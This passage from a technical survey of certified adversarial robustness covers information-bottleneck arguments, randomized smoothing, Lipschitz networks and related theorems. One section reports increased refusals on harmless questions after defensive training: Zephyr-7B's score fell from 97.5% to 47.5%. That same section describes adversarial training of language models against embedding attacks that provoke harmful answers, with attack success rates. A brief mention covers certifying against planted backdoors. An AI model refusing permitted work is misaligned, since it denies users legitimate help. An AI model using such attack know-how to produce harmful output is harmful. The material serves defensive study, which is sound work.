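Measuring the information in ordinary networks is harder. When a network is deterministic and its inputs are continuous, I(Z;X) is usually infinite, so any finite measurement depends on how the researcher groups or blurs the values. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts the resulting dispute over whether training compresses the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky described a fitting phase followed by a longer compression phase. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in ReLU networks, but Gabrié and colleagues later found that one can occur if the input contains irrelevant information. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) attribute the information bottleneck principle's limited practical use to such ambiguities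 and to the difficulty of estimation. Their alternative, based on information that features provide only in combination, shows compression in ReLU networks too. Settling this dispute would not produce a certificate, because the argument from compression to robustness has gaps even when every quantity is known exactly.

### From compression to robustness

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

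1. An adversarial change alters only parts of the input that are irrelevant to the label.
2. An encoder with high I(Z;Y) and low I(Z;X) carries little information about those parts.
3. If Z carries little information about a part of the input, changing that part hardly changes Z.
4. If Z hardly changes, the answer stays the same.

The second premise has a proof. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, consider a part N of the input that is independent of the label and show that

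I(N;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z).

Suppose an encoder maps an input X to a representation Z, and N is a variable independent of the label Y. Z depends on N and Y only through X, so I(X;Z) is at least I(N,Y;Z), the information Z carries about N and Y together. Because N and Y are independent, I(N,Y;Z) is at least I(N;Z) + I(Y;Z). If Z carries 1.2 bits about X and 1 bit about Y, it therefore carries at most 0.2 bits about N.

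This result assumes the training labels are correct, and bottleneck training can fail badly when they are wrong. Huang and colleagues found that, with random noise in 50% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, an ordinary network reached 79.4% accuracy, while the variational bottleneck reached 10.0%, the level of random guessing. The setting β = 0.01 may have contributed, since Alemi and colleagues' digit classifier also began to fail near that value.

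The fourth premise holds if the decoder has a large enough margin and a small enough Lipschitz constant. The first and third premises can both be false even if the encoder has a perfect bottleneck score.

### Two encoders with the same score

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, u and v, between 0 and 1. The number u is uniformly distributed, and the label is 1 when u exceeds ½ and 0 otherwise. The range of v is divided into 1,000 cells of width 0.001, numbered from 0. When the label is 1, v lies in a random odd-numbered cell, and when the label is 0, in a random even-numbered one. One encoder reads only u and outputs 1 if u exceeds ½. The other reads only v and outputs 1 if its cell is odd-numbered.

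Both encoders output the label on every input that occurs, so each keeps 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, and scores 1 − β. By the inequality above, neither keeps any information about anything independent of the label. Because their outputs agree on all these inputs, any measure computed from the joint distribution of inputs, labels and outputs has the same value for both encoders.

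An attacker who can change each number by 0.001 can move v into a neighbouring cell and flip the second encoder's output on every input. The first encoder is vulnerable only when u is within 0.001 of ½, which is 0.2% of inputs.

The first premise fails here because the attacker changes a feature that predicts the label perfectly. The third fails because the attacked inputs, such as one with u = 0.7 and v in an even cell, never occur naturally. They have probability zero, so mutual information does not depend on what an encoder does with them.

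Adding noise to the representation does not help either. A variational encoder could give Z a mean of 3 for odd cells and −3 for even ones, with a standard deviation of 1. It would get the same score as an encoder that assigns those means to the two halves of u's range, because the encoder adds the noise only after it has identified the cell.

Rare inputs cause a similar problem. An encoder that outputs 1 in a region containing a millionth of all inputs, and 0 elsewhere, keeps only about 0.00002 bits of information about the input, but its output still flips at the edge of that region. Shrinking the region lowers the information further without removing the flip, so no positive upper limit on I(Z;X) can guarantee that neighbouring inputs have similar representations.

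### Bounding the divergence for every pair of neighbours

Mutual information is the average over inputs x of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)), which compares the representation of one input with that of the whole population. A robustness certificate must compare x with each neighbour x′ and hold for the worst one. Adding noise to the input makes it possible to bound this worst-case difference.

Suppose normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to both numbers in the example. The noisy copies of v spread over hundreds of cells, so the second encoder outputs 0 and 1 almost equally often and gets no useful certificate. At u = 0.7, the first encoder outputs 1 on 97.7% of the copies, which certifies a radius of 0.2.

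Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, obtained such a bound from differential privacy, a way of randomising database results so that no single record affects them much. Their method, PixelDP, treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised scoring function M must satisfy

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^a·P(M(x′) ∈ S) + b

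for every pair of inputs within a distance L of each other and every set S of outputs. (The privacy literature calls these constants ε and δ.) Class scores between 0 and 1 then obey the same inequality on average. If the winning class has an expected score of pA at x and the runner-up has pB, the winner's score at x′ is at least (pA − b)/e^a, and no other class scores more than e^a·pB + b. The answer therefore cannot change if

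pA > e^(2a)·pB + (1 + e^a)·b.

For pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and b = 0, this requires a to be below 1.10. The constant b is not a failure probability, and the certificate is exact if the expected scores are exact. Estimating the scores from samples adds a separate chance of error, as it does in CERTIFY.

Any computation on M's output preserves the privacy condition, so the noise can also be added after the first few layers. This requires a known Lipschitz constant for those layers, and the later layers must have no other access to the input. If the constant is 2, the noise must be twice as large as with a constant of 1 to give the same guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues applied PixelDP to Inception, a large ImageNet classifier, when earlier certified defences had been limited to small networks.

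The certified radius depends on which measure of divergence the proof uses. For example, suppose a classifier with two classes returns class A with probability pA = 0.9 when normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. For two inputs a distance L apart, the KL divergence between the distributions of their noisy versions is L²/(2σ²) nats. The predicted class can change only if the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

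Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by √(KL/2), which is L/(2σ) here. Keeping this bound below 0.4 certifies a radius of 0.8σ. The exact total variation is 2Φ(L/(2σ)) − 1, which certifies a radius of 1.05σ at the same threshold.

The Neyman-Pearson argument behind randomized smoothing certifies a radius of 1.28σ because it also uses the starting probability of 0.9. At a distance of 1.05σ, the largest possible drop in an event's probability is from 0.7 to 0.3. An event that starts at 0.9 can drop only to 0.59, so A is still the predicted class.

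The KL divergence can also give a radius without Pinsker's inequality. Changing the probabilities of "A" and "not A" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each requires a divergence of 0.51 nats, so by the data-processing inequality the answer is safe within a radius of 1.01σ. Rényi divergences generalise the KL divergence by adding an adjustable order, and the best order gives a radius of 1.03σ.

| What the proof uses | Certified radius at pA = 0.9 |
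|---|---|
| PixelDP condition with the standard rule for normal noise | 0.39σ |
| KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality | 0.80σ |
| KL divergence directly | 1.01σ |
| Rényi divergence of the best order | 1.03σ |
| Exact total variation | 1.05σ |
| Neyman-Pearson argument | 1.28σ |

The ranking changes with pA. At pA = 0.99, using the KL divergence directly gives a certified radius of 1.80σ, total variation gives 1.32σ, and the Neyman-Pearson argument gives 2.33σ.

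PixelDP's figure is low because it uses a conservative rule for choosing the noise, σ = L·√(2 ln(1.25/b))/a, and bounds the two classes separately. The privacy condition itself is strong enough to give the full 1.28σ. At that distance, normal noise satisfies the condition with a = 0.82 and b = 0.27, so the runner-up's probability is at most e^0.82 × 0.1 + 0.27, or 0.50.

KL divergence and total variation are f-divergences. An f-divergence between distributions P and Q is the average of f(P/Q) over samples from Q, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. According to *CRFL* (2021), Dvijotham and colleagues showed in 2020 that convex optimisation can efficiently find the worst case over all noise distributions within a given f-divergence of the original. *CRFL* applies the idea to noise in a network's parameters to certify jointly trained models against backdoors planted by participants.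 *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses a similar optimisation for classifiers with noise in both weights and inputs.

### What the Xu-Raginsky bound controls

Another well-known bound concerns the information that a network's trained parameters W contain about its training data D. This is different from the information that a representation contains about an input. In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017), Xu and Raginsky bounded the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the average loss on new data and on the training data. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most

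√(I(D;W)/(2n)),

with the information in nats. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 nats, the gap is at most 0.1. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 would require the parameters to contain no more than 10 nats about the whole training set.

The bound is an average over the random choice of training set and any randomness in training, so it does not apply to a particular trained network or a single input. I(D;W) is also hard to estimate because it depends on how the parameters would vary across training sets. It can be infinite when training is deterministic. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) describes related bounds, including one by Alabdulmohsin that uses total variation instead of KL divergence.

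A small generalisation gap does not imply robustness. The encoder that reads v makes no errors on training data or new data, so its gap is zero, yet an attacker can fool it every time. The theorem also applies to a worst-case loss that equals 1 if any allowed change to the input causes an error. For the same encoder, this loss is 1 on both training and new data, so the gap is again zero. Bounding robust error on new data would first require a certified bound on robust error over the training data, and the result would still only bound an average over inputs.

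### Reweighting attacks on language models

Four papers from 2026 use information measures to train or assess robust models. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which changes how adversarial training weights prompts. Earlier methods alter the embeddings (the vectors that represent a prompt's words inside the model) to provoke a harmful answer, then average the losses over all prompts. WARDEN gives more weight to the prompts on which the attack works best.

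Let P give equal weight to every training sample, and let Q be any other weighting with KL(Q‖P) at most ρ. The theorem behind WARDEN states that the maximum over Q of

(average loss under Q) − κ·KL(Q‖P)

equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of

λρ + (λ + κ)·log(average under P of exp(loss/(λ + κ))).

Here κ is a small positive constant that keeps the calculation stable. The second expression is convex and has one unknown, so a program can solve it for each batch. For example, the plain average of four losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 is 2. If we ignore κ, a limit of ρ = 0.1 allows the weight of the hardest sample to rise from 25% to 46%, which makes the worst-case average 2.83.

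The theorem requires little more than a finite set of samples and positive values for ρ and κ, and its bound is easy to compute. But any weighting that includes a new prompt has an infinite KL divergence from P, so the worst case covers only different mixtures of the prompts and attacks already in the training data. The losses also come from attacks, so each may be smaller than the true worst-case loss for its prompt. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

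The tests of WARDEN used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 40 harmful requests and four types of attack. Adding WARDEN to the CAPO method reduced the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%, with little change in usefulness. When λ was fixed at 5 instead of adjusted, the success rate was 53.6%, higher than without WARDEN.

Some of the other improvements came with more refusals. On Zephyr-7B, the attack success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model's score on 40 harmless questions fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack, but its score on harmless questions fell from 100% to 65%. If the attacked requests were a random sample, no successes in 40 attempts would still be compatible with an attack success rate of up to 7% at 95% confidence.

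### A KL bound on robustness to noise

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, study probabilistic robustness (PR), the probability that a network still classifies an input correctly after a random change. They compare the distribution of changes, p_dis, with a second distribution, p_vic, that favours inputs with a high loss and is proportional to exp(c·loss) for a constant c. They prove that

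PR ≥ 1 − (log Z − H(p_dis) − KL(p_dis‖p_vic))/γ,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in p_vic add up to 1, and γ is the smallest value of c·loss at any misclassified point. The theorem requires γ to be positive.

The KL divergence is unnecessary because, as the theorem's own proof shows, the expression in brackets equals c times the average loss under random changes. The theorem is therefore an instance of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. The cross-entropy loss of a misclassified input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so if a share q of the noisy copies is misclassified, the average loss is at least 0.69q. This means q is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 gives a PR of at least about 90%, while an average above 0.69 gives no information.

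This bound is simple to estimate by sampling, but counting the misclassified copies in the same sample estimates PR directly. A high PR does not certify the network against changes chosen by an attacker, but it can help certify a smoothed version of the network. If the changes are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and PR is at least 0.9, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of at least 1.28σ.

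In the experiments, robustness to random changes rose while robustness to chosen changes fell. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, replacing ordinary adversarial training with the new method raised PR at the largest noise level from 77.0% to 80.6%, but lowered accuracy under PGD attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 from 45.8% to 32.5%. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, PR rose from 59.0% to 67.1% and accuracy under attack fell from 24.0% to 17.3%. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call the decrease in accuracy under attack nominal.

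The training procedure also differs from the theory in two respects. The theory assumes exact samples from a distribution of adversarial examples, but the method approximates them with Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps with added noise. At the method's step size of 0.3, standard Langevin sampling would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 at each step. The method uses a standard deviation of 0.001, so it is closer to an ordinary gradient attack. The theory also gives each sample a weight that shrinks as its loss grows, but the method's setting makes the weights almost equal. A sample whose loss is 5 higher than another's gets only 0.5% less weight. In the reported experiments, the weights improved PR by up to 3 percentage points and sometimes not at all, so variation between training runs may explain part of the effect.

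### Distillation with a bottleneck loss

In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) train a small network to imitate two larger teacher networks, one trained adversarially and the other trained only on unaltered images. The method extends an earlier one that used a single, adversarially trained teacher.

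The loss takes its form from the information bottleneck but contains no mutual information. The label term becomes the cross-entropy between the teachers' predictions and the student's, and the compression term becomes a weighted squared difference between their internal features. A student could make this difference zero by copying a teacher that keeps every detail of the image, so a low value does not imply compression. Takahashi and colleagues offer no robustness theorem for the method, so there is no bound to compute on the trained network, and their evidence is its accuracy under attack.

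On CIFAR-10, using features from both teachers raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.25% to 84.02%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, rose from 51.81% to 51.89%, a difference of eight images in the 10,000-image test set. With another training setup, accuracy on unaltered images rose by a similar amount, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.78% to 51.39%. The student's size had a much larger effect. For the single-teacher method, enlarging the student from 1 million to 11 million parameters raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 51.8%.

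### A capability-robustness bound for robots

Vision-language-action models turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's next movement. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, argues that such models must trade capability against robustness. Let A* be an expert's action, A the model's action on an image X, and A′ its action on the attacked image X′ = X + δ. Tai measures capability by I(A*;A) and robustness by I(A;A′) − I(A;δ), and proves that

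I(A*;A) + I(A;A′) − I(A;δ) ≤ H(A*) + I(X;X′).

The theorem assumes that actions take finitely many values and that any randomness in the model's response to the attacked image is independent of the original image, action and change. The proof also uses the facts that capability cannot exceed H(A*), that I(A;A′) is at most I(X;X′) by the data-processing inequality, and that I(A;δ) cannot be negative.

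This does not imply a trade-off. If one number is at most 5 and another is at most 10, their sum is at most 15, but raising the first doesn't require lowering the second. In Tai's own example of a tight bound, capability and robustness are both at their maximum. The correct action there is the observation itself, the model returns what it observes, and the noise is independent of the observation.

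The robustness measure can also be misleading. Suppose a robot chooses left and right equally often, and an attack always swaps the two. The original action determines the attacked one, so the mutual information I(A;A′) is one bit, the maximum for two actions, even though the attack changes every action. A robot that always turns left, even under attack, has a robustness of zero by this measure.

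In tests of the OpenVLA-7B model on simulated tasks with an attack limit of 8/255, capability and robustness added up to about 8 nats, while the inequality's estimated upper limit was about 3,900. Tai reports no violations in 308 test settings, but the gap is so large that the real-model tests would have passed even with large measurement errors. A version based on the model's image encoder lowers the estimate of the second information term to between 61 and 116 nats.

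Both estimates of I(X;X′) use a formula for Gaussian noise that is independent of the image. The changes made by the attacks depend on the image, so the formula is not a proven upper bound for them. If an attacker leaves the image unchanged, which the 8/255 limit allows, I(X;X′) equals the full entropy of the image.

Measured robustness hardly varied with attack strength, averaging 1.24 nats at 2/255 and 1.30 nats at 16/255. Yet Tai cites earlier work in which attacks at 16/255 reduced the model's success rate from 95% to below 5%. On one set of tasks, adversarial training lowered measured robustness at 8/255 from 1.37 to 0.16 nats.

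## How much robustness has been certified

On CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in recent work is about 82% for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255 and about 42% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The best ordinary classifiers correctly label nearly all of these images when unaltered. On ImageNet, certified accuracy is lower for deterministic certificates and much higher for probabilistic ones.

### Results at matched settings

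The table below compares the Lipschitz networks BRONet and LipNeXt, certified training with AD-CERT, and randomized smoothing as Cohen and colleagues ran it in 2019. It also includes SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network designed for the ℓ∞ norm. Lai and colleagues report the figures for BRONet, Hu and colleagues those for LipNeXt, and Melis and colleagues those for AD-CERT and SortNet. A certificate for one radius also holds for any smaller radius, so smoothing's results at radii of 0.25 (CIFAR-10) and 0.5 (ImageNet) are lower bounds on its certified accuracy at 36/255 (about 0.14).

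| Setting | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Parameters | Extra images | Work per certificate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 68 million | none | one run | deterministic |
| | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 68 million | 4 million generated | one run | deterministic |
| | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 256 million | none | one run | deterministic |
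| | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 512 million | generated | one run | deterministic |
| | Smoothing | 75% | at least 61% | 1.7 million | none | 100,000 runs | probabilistic |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 7-layer network | none | 26 seconds | deterministic |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% | 7-layer network | none | 4 seconds | deterministic |
| | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | not stated | none | one run | deterministic |
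| ImageNet, ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | 86 million | 2 million generated | one run | deterministic |
| | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | 2 billion | none | one run | deterministic |
| | Smoothing | 67% | at least 49% | 26 million | none | 100,000 runs | probabilistic |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | 2 billion | none | one run | deterministic |
| | Smoothing | 57% | 37% | 26 million | none | 100,000 runs | probabilistic |

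The AD-CERT times are averages over 10,000 test images, measured on part of an A100 graphics processor. The averages include misclassified images, which the verifier skips, so a hard image takes far longer than the average.

Results in different norms are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, less than one brightness step. Guaranteeing an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 by this conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of 111/255. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so by this conversion it could certify at most 55.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, compared with 65.1% for AD-CERT. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) says that the same conversion, applied to smoothing, gives state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates. But an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an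 ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers certified only 22% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, according to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023).

Smoothing compares better with Lipschitz networks as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 58% of images at a radius of 0.5, more than the largest LipNeXt certifies at a radius of 0.42, even with the help of generated images. On ImageNet, smoothing was already ahead in 2019, with a network about one eightieth the size of LipNeXt. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues' *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used denoised smoothing to raise smoothing's certified accuracy there to 71% at a radius of 0.5.

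Without a denoiser, smoothing certifies far more images if the network was trained on noisy ones. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of earlier methods, smoothing with uniform noise certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 (the sum of the absolute changes) when the network had been trained on noisy images, and 10.2% when it had not.

Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The second point is weak, because the same number of samples can give a far lower rate with only a slightly smaller certified radius. Their objection to the amount of computation smoothing needs is stronger. That computation limits most evaluations to at most 1,000 test images, which leaves a margin of error of several percentage points.

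Larger models and more training data account for much of the progress among deterministic methods. LipNeXt certifies 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images and BRONet 70.6% when each has about 65 million parameters and trains without extra images. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a percentage point of a LipNeXt that has 23 times as many parameters.

Certified training has improved mainly at small ℓ∞ limits. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 9 percentage points more images than a well-tuned run of plain interval training. At 8/255, it certifies only 0.6 points more, although its clean accuracy is 5 points higher. The largest images Melis and colleagues tested AD-CERT on were from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. AD-CERT certified 28.2% of them at 1/255.

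### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The best certified accuracy at that limit is 42%, but the two figures measure different things. A network's true robustness lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The figures also come from different networks, and results for single networks suggest that most of the difference comes from how the networks were trained to behave.

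AD-CERT's network at 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.8% and an accuracy of 36.7% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.9 points. The network's teacher, which is nearly uncertifiable, reached 73.6% on clean images and 42.0% under attack. Making the student verifiable lowered clean accuracy by 20 points and accuracy under attack by 5.

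For Lipschitz networks, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is wider and grows with the radius. For a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues measured 69.9% certified accuracy and 76.1% accuracy under attack at 36/255, but 40.4% and 62.6% at 108/255. The gap probably grows partly because the certificate assumes the margin falls as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows all the way to the boundary, which is less realistic over longer distances. Some of the 22-point gap at 108/255 could also come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

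The larger BRONet has 68.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 2/255, slightly more than AD-CERT's 68.4%. Converting BRONet's ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ would give a certified accuracy of at most 42.5% at 2/255, so two networks with similar accuracy under attack can differ by more than 20 points in certified accuracy.

### More data and larger networks

Adding four million generated images to the training set raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points, more than most architecture changes have. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* attributes such gains to generated images being easier to classify on average, which reduces the share of hard images in the training set so that training can focus on a robust boundary for the rest. Training on generated images alone lowered performance.

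The benefit of generated images varies by method. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), they raised SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 by only 1.4 points, to 41.8%, the highest at that limit among the works compared here. Removing dropout helped SortNet with the extra images but hurt it without them, which suggests that the images help partly by reducing overfitting.

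In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert measured how certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the amount of training data. Brau and colleagues summarise the result as logarithmic growth, with each doubling of the training set adding about 5% of certified accuracy. If this means percentage points, a gain of 20 points takes 16 times as much data. Expanding CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to just over 4 million takes more than six doublings, which would add over 30 points at that rate. BRONet gained 7.7 points from adding generated images, so either generated images add much less accuracy than the doubling rule implies or the gain per doubling shrinks as the training set grows.

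When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging it beyond 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the network overfitted. The gains continued on ImageNet, which has far more images. On a subset with 400 classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt in four steps, each roughly doubling the number of parameters. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, by 1.6 to 2.0 points at each step. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

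Accuracy under attack also rises slowly with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size and data, and predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90% on CIFAR-10. Their 74% network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Closing the remaining gap would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many. They also showed people some of the images that fooled the network and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits, which suggests that the usual test counts some justified changes of label as errors.

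### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with identical settings but different seeds. All reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. Le and Cao then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, allowing up to five minutes per image. With perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.007, it certified 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points between networks. For networks that detected frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, this standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points.

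Le and Cao compare this variation with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points. Le and Cao conclude that many published gains are unconvincing.

The comparison is unfair for most of those papers because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way. Such networks are hard to verify except at tiny limits, and their certified accuracy falls steeply once the verifier starts to fail. The average certified accuracy of the digit networks dropped from 82% to 22% as the limit rose from 0.006 to 0.008, so a small difference in how easy a network is to verify changes the result for many images. The verifier may also have timed out on some images for which the network is robust.

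Certified training produces much more stable results. Across three seeds on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, Melis and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.15 points for AD-CERT, 0.32 for CC-DIST and 0.90 for MTL-IBP. But the leading methods differ by equally small amounts. AD-CERT's published advantage over CC-DIST at that limit is 0.32 points, which a change of seed could produce.

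Choosing the best seed is not a reliable remedy. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks that did well on one half of the digits also did well on the other, with a correlation above 0.96. But for the Mars photographs, the lowest correlation is given as 0.31 in one part of the paper and 0.46 in another.

### Concentration of measure

Several theorems suggest that robustness is limited in high dimensions, however good the training. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions almost every point lies close to any set whose probability isn't extremely small.

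Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in n dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. Of all the sets with probability 1%, a half-space has the fewest inputs within any given distance of it. Its boundary lies 2.33 from the centre of the distribution, since Φ(−2.33) = 0.01, so the half of all inputs on its side of the centre are within 2.33 of it. At least half of all inputs are therefore within 2.33 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. For n = 3,072, two random inputs are typically 78 apart, so a change of 2.33 is small. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only increases the distance to 4.75.

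*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to two classes spread evenly over concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The theorem assumes this distribution and a classifier that makes some errors on the inner sphere. On a sphere of radius 1, the distances shrink by a factor of √n. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts half of the inner sphere within about 0.1 of an error, although the classes are 0.3 apart and a perfect classifier would be robust. The error rate would have to be below roughly one in 100 billion for half of the inner sphere to be at least 0.3 from any error.

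*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) covers more general distributions on the cube of inputs with values between 0 and 1. It assumes that a class's probability density never exceeds some number V, where V = 1 means an even spread over the cube, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. The argument then shows that the share of the class that is both correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of ε is at most

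V × (1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε)).

With V = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.6%. With V = 1,000 it is about 6, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube. Even if each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values were limited only to half of its range, V would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the bound would be uninformative for ε below about 26.

High dimension alone is therefore not enough. Shafahi and colleagues point out that replacing each pixel with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the dimension and doubles every ℓ2 distance without changing the classification problem. The increase in V offsets the increase in dimension.

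In *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that a smooth generator g turns normally distributed random numbers z into images, rather than that images have a density on the cube. If g has Lipschitz constant L and a classifier divides the images into two equally likely classes, then a share of at least 2Φ(η/L) − 1 of the images lies within η of an image in the other class, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At least half therefore lie within 0.67L. With 100 random numbers, two values of z are typically 14 apart, so if g stretches all directions equally, 0.67L is about 5% of the typical distance between two images.

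This bound holds for every classifier, even one that always gives the true label. So if its premises hold, many images are close to images of another class, and a classifier is correct to change its answer between them. But real photographs may not satisfy the premises. A smooth generator that produces both cats and lorries must also produce a continuous series of images between them, whereas a collection of photographs can have a gap between the two classes.

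Measurements on CIFAR-10 support this reply. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest pair of training images with different labels is 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54/255. Balls of radius 8/255 around images with different labels therefore don't overlap, so some function labels every training image correctly and robustly within that radius. The measurement covers a finite sample, so it does not show that the same holds for all possible photographs or that training can find a function that also works on new ones.

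### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Under their theorem, robustness must fall as accuracy rises, whereas Tai's inequality between information measures does not imply such a tradeoff. In their distribution, the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals the label with probability p, and each of d other features is normally distributed with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1.

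With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift the average's expected value from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label, which reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

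The theorem covers every classifier, including ones that combine the two kinds of feature. If ordinary accuracy is 1 − δ, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of at least 2η is at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy can keep at most 19% under attack, while one with 95% accuracy can keep 95%.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can reverse the meaning of all the weak features and that the strong feature is sometimes wrong. After the attack, 900 of the 901 features have exactly the distribution they would have for the other label. If the strong feature were always right (p = 1), it alone would give perfect accuracy and robustness, and the trade-off would disappear. The separation between CIFAR-10's classes suggests that an attacker limited to 8/255 cannot turn one natural image into another, so the theorem alone does not explain the results on such data.

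Prach and Lampert offer a different explanation, that there is too little training data. They construct a problem for which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but the amount of data needed to learn the robust one grows exponentially. If they are right, today's certified accuracies are limited more by the size of the training sets than by what a classifier could achieve.

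## Whether the certified network is the one that runs

The deterministic certificates behind these accuracy figures are proofs about functions on real numbers. The network that a computer runs is a slightly different function, because the computer rounds the result of almost every step. The difference is usually far smaller than the certificate's margin, but someone can design a network that exploits the difference to make a valid proof misleading. Errors in a certifier's code or arithmetic can also produce false certificates without any attacker.

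### Rounding and the order of addition

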